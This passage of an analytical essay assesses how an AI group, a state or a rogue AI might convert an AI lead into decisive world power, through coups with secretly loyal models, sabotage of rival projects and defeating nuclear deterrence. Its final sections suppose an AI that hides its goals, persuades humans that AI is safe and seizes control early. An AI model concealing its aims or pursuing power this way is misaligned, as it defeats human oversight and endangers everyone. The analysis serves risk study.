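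Money can also be used to hire people, most of whom would not need to know whom they were really working for. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the authorities would see nothing unusual. The persuasion experiments add less to the case for recruiting helpers, since they mostly got strangers to change an opinion for a while, give a few pence or sign a petition. Each new helper also increases the risk that someone might reveal the plan.

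Gaining access is the first step that would slow the group down. AISI's results suggest that many ordinary company networks would not keep such an AI out for long, but somebody would still have to get inside a system with no outside connection. Controlling a factory's computers would also not be enough to control the factory, because suppliers have to keep delivering and workers who get strange orders can stop the machines. A captured laboratory would still have to run its slow experiments, and the group would have to keep its secret until they finished.

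### Persuading a few people at the top

Winning over someone who already has power might make much of the chain unnecessary. The blog post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would need to be only slightly more persuasive than the best humans, because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all came to rule countries with only human abilities. The AI could choose an ambitious person and help them do the same. Its first targets might be the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well. A large part of the world's population talks to these companies' products, which also write software that runs almost everywhere.

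One objection is that these dictators were lucky. The post replies that Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity, and that an AI could also wait. It could back many people at once and give more help to those who made progress. Backing more people would raise the chance that one of them took power but, as with break-ins, also the chance that somebody exposed the whole scheme.

One commenter doubts that AI will become superhuman at persuasion soon, because evolution has been improving people's ability to persuade one another for a very long time and has never selected for mathematics in the same way. The experiments in which AI beat elite debaters count against this, at least for text. But no heads of state or chief executives took part, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether AI could persuade them. Such people also have advisers, boards and rivals. A chief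 executive under an AI's influence would still need engineers to carry out the orders, unless AI had replaced the engineers too.

Persuading one leader also would not meet the strict definition of a decisive advantage, which requires stopping all others from developing stronger technology. The post mentions Stalin, whose country built an atomic bomb under his rule. He had about as much power at home as any modern ruler, but he could not stop the United States from building a hydrogen bomb.

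### Taking over one country

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a less ambitious goal, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Its central point is that rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to sign, so a coup needs at least some of them to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

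The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Somebody at an AI company might train models with a secret loyalty that would go unnoticed when governments and armies started using them. Or a few people might keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan a coup, write its propaganda and hack the other side's systems. None of these requires a new kind of weapon, because the plotters capture institutions that already have weapons.

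Seizing power in one country is possible without new technology. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them succeeded. But most of those countries had weaker institutions than the countries that lead in AI, and the plotters usually had soldiers on their side from the start. AI could replace planners, analysts and censors fairly quickly, since they work at computers. Replacing soldiers would require building large numbers of armed robots or drones.

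Several obstacles that protect a country from other countries do not protect it from its own leaders. Nuclear weapons do not deter a coup, because nobody threatens to bomb their own capital, and plotters who win gain control of the weapons. Plotters may not need to hack offline systems if they can order staff to give them access. Rivals with similar AI would still matter, but they would have to be domestic, such as a second AI company, a court or part of the army. A government that controlled every leading AI company could remove that protection too.

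*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a democracy whose national project won the race to superintelligence might not stay a democracy, because an AI that could defeat foreign armies would also give the people who controlled it enormous power at home.

A coup would give the plotters control of only one country. But it could change what that country is willing to do, which matters under pimpale's test. A government that no longer answered to voters, courts or generals might take actions that its predecessor would have rejected.

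### Nuclear retaliation

A state that wants to dominate other states has to deal with their nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He also thought a lead of a few months might be enough. Katzke and Futerman accept the claim for the sake of argument and work out what it requires. The AI would have to produce a very rapid leap in military power, because other states could keep up with a gradual one. It would also have to prevent nuclear powers from credibly threatening to retaliate.

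That means defeating their second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might weaken it. This table takes its first column from their list and adds a second column showing what each method would need besides software.

| Way to weaken a second strike | What it would need besides software |
|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Probably new sensors across large areas of ocean |
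| Finding mobile missile launchers | Enough satellites and aircraft to watch them constantly |
| Deceiving the rival's leaders | Very little |
| Shooting down missiles | Interceptors, test flights and years of production |

If physical science and manufacturing keep their present pace, whoever holds an advanced AI would have to rely mainly on deception, hacking and better analysis of data from existing sensors. Deception could backfire, since a government that cannot tell what is happening might decide to launch its nuclear weapons.

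Partial success is not enough either. Suppose a rival has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all 100 is only 37%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each. An attack on a shared command system could do better, because one flaw might disable everything at once. But some forces can act without that system. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, with orders for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and an AI could not alter these letters by hacking computers.

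The attacker could not rehearse any of this against the real target, yet would have to be very confident of success before starting. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing a major city to do so.

A second strike is less useful against gradual pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "strategic monopoly", in which one state can ignore its rivals' nuclear weapons, from "subnuclear dominance", in which it can defeat them in every other way. A state with subnuclear dominance could shut down a rival's power grid, but it could not safely invade. Whether this would be decisive depends on how the victim responds. A government would probably threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but it seems less likely to start one because its AI projects kept failing for reasons nobody could prove. A state that used its lead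 for such sabotage might pass the strict test without making its rivals' missiles useless.

### Sabotage by either side

For now, rivals are more likely to sabotage the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let another build a superintelligence, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A worried state would begin with spying. It could then secretly damage the leader's training runs, launch open cyberattacks on its data centres and finally bomb them. The leader could put its data centres underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could interfere before it was finished. If every state expected this response, none would try to win outright.

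In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the standoff would be so reliable. Everyone would have to believe that superintelligence was close, that a rival would act to prevent it, and that the action would either work or lead to total war. States have often failed to act in clearer cases. North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz also thinks sabotage might gain only a few months, and that human saboteurs will become less effective as AIs take over more of the work and checking.

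Another difficulty, raised in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), is that security at AI companies would have to be good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough for other governments to see what was going on and interfere. Even then, a lead in mathematics or software may be hard to see, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not a new algorithm or a broken cipher.

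Theft can also close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means keeping out the best-resourced states. A rival with the chips and skill to use the leader's model could therefore steal it instead of building its own. They also doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. On an imaginary capability scale, an AI at level 30 might defeat rivals whose AI was at level 15, but not rivals at level 29. At hacking, open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones.

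Suppose, for illustration, that getting money takes one month, finding people takes three and gaining access to industry takes six. The group would then need ten months to reach the control link in the chain. A rival seven months behind would have the same AI before then, and could use it to find the group's break-ins and repair the flaws. The group could save time by working on some links in parallel, but only where one link did not need the results of another.

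A leader could itself try to use sabotage to keep its lead. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI, whose code detects other people's AI projects and subtly damages them until Google dominates the world. A leader three months ahead that slowed every rival to a tenth of its normal speed would be nearly 14 months ahead after a year. This may be the shortest route to a decisive advantage under the strict definition, because the leader would stop its rivals directly, without needing factories, an invasion or a new weapon.

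Sabotage of rival AI projects would still be difficult to sustain. Stuxnet took years to prepare, damaged one plant and did not stop Iran's nuclear programme. AI projects are easier targets in one respect, because they consist largely of software, but their owners are among the most capable defenders. The leader would have to keep sabotaging every rival project, including secret government ones, without anyone noticing. A rival that noticed could move its work to disconnected computers or retaliate against the leader's data centres, possibly by bombing them.

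Speed could make such a crisis more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that if history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within a day would probably have led to a much riskier choice.

### An AI acting for itself

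An AI with its own goals would start out weaker than a government, because it would have no army and no legal rights, and its owners could switch it off. But it might gain control while still officially confined. Sotala suggests that a company could come to follow an AI's advice because the advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by overruling it.

Nuclear deterrence would also work differently, because a government could not easily threaten an AI whose copies ran in a dozen countries, including its own. But the AI would still need chips, electricity and people to maintain them, so a nuclear war would be a disaster for it as well. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI could do with power if civilisation could not yet run without humans. Another answered that it would convince people that AI was safe, get them to build robots faster and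 take over afterwards. That might work, but building enough robots to replace human workers would probably take years, and the AI would have to keep its plans secret throughout.

An AI might not be willing to wait that long. Suppose it has a 5% chance of taking over today and would have a 30% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that some other AI acts first. Waiting would cut its chance to 3%, so it would do better to act now. Sotala argues from similar reasoning that several AIs might attack early even though each expects to fail. These AIs could do enormous harm without coming close to ruling the world. Sotala calls an advantage large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, with ten million deaths or more, a "major strategic advantage". This standard is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, and the obstacles to lasting control would not necessarily prevent an AI from meeting it.

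The same problem affects a state that wins an AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the state would have a decisive advantage only if it could still control its AI. Faster improvement in the AI would give the state a bigger lead but less time to make sure the AI was following orders.

### Multiplying the chances

Every step of a scenario has to succeed, just as all four premises have to hold. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for a hypothetical American project to control AI worldwide, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and keeping control of the AI. Turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage is only one of them. If the project had an 80% chance of meeting each challenge, and those chances were independent, it would have a 21% chance of meeting all seven.

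The table applies this method to the four-link chain for a group trying to dominate the whole world. All the figures are illustrative, not estimates. Each probability assumes that the earlier links have worked.

| Link | Overall chance | If the AI is far ahead (25% likely) | If it is not (75% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| People | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Access | 30% | 75% | 15% |
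| Control | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| All four | 1.4% | 26% | 0% |

Multiplying the overall chances gives 1.4%, but this treats the links as independent. The same AI has to do the work in all of them, and one good enough to break into a weapons factory is probably also good at making money. The last two columns allow for this. Their average, weighted by how likely each case is, matches the overall chance for each link, but the chance of completing the chain rises to 25% of 26%, or 6.4%, which is more than four times as high.

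Alternative routes also raise the total. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage and stresses that one does not rule out another. Suppose there are three independent ways to get through the money, people and access links, each with the 14.4% chance that the overall column implies. The chance that at least one works would be 37%. If all three then faced the same nuclear-armed rivals, with a 10% chance of getting past them, the total would be 3.7%. Even a thousand routes could not raise it above 10%.

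Routes can also affect one another. If a government discovered one large break-in, it might disconnect its most important systems and tighten security everywhere, which would make every other route harder. But a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks that people attempting a coup would make it much easier for an AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI with the job and would have few humans to check on it.

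The control link depends most on who is trying and what they want. For a faction that wants only its own country, nuclear retaliation hardly matters, so its chance at that link might be 40% instead of 10%, which would raise the simple product from 1.4% to 5.8%. For a state facing nuclear rivals, the chance would be above 10% if secret sabotage could hold every rival back for years, but close to zero if the rivals would notice and respond in time. In the latter case, better hacking, more money and extra routes would make almost no difference to the product.
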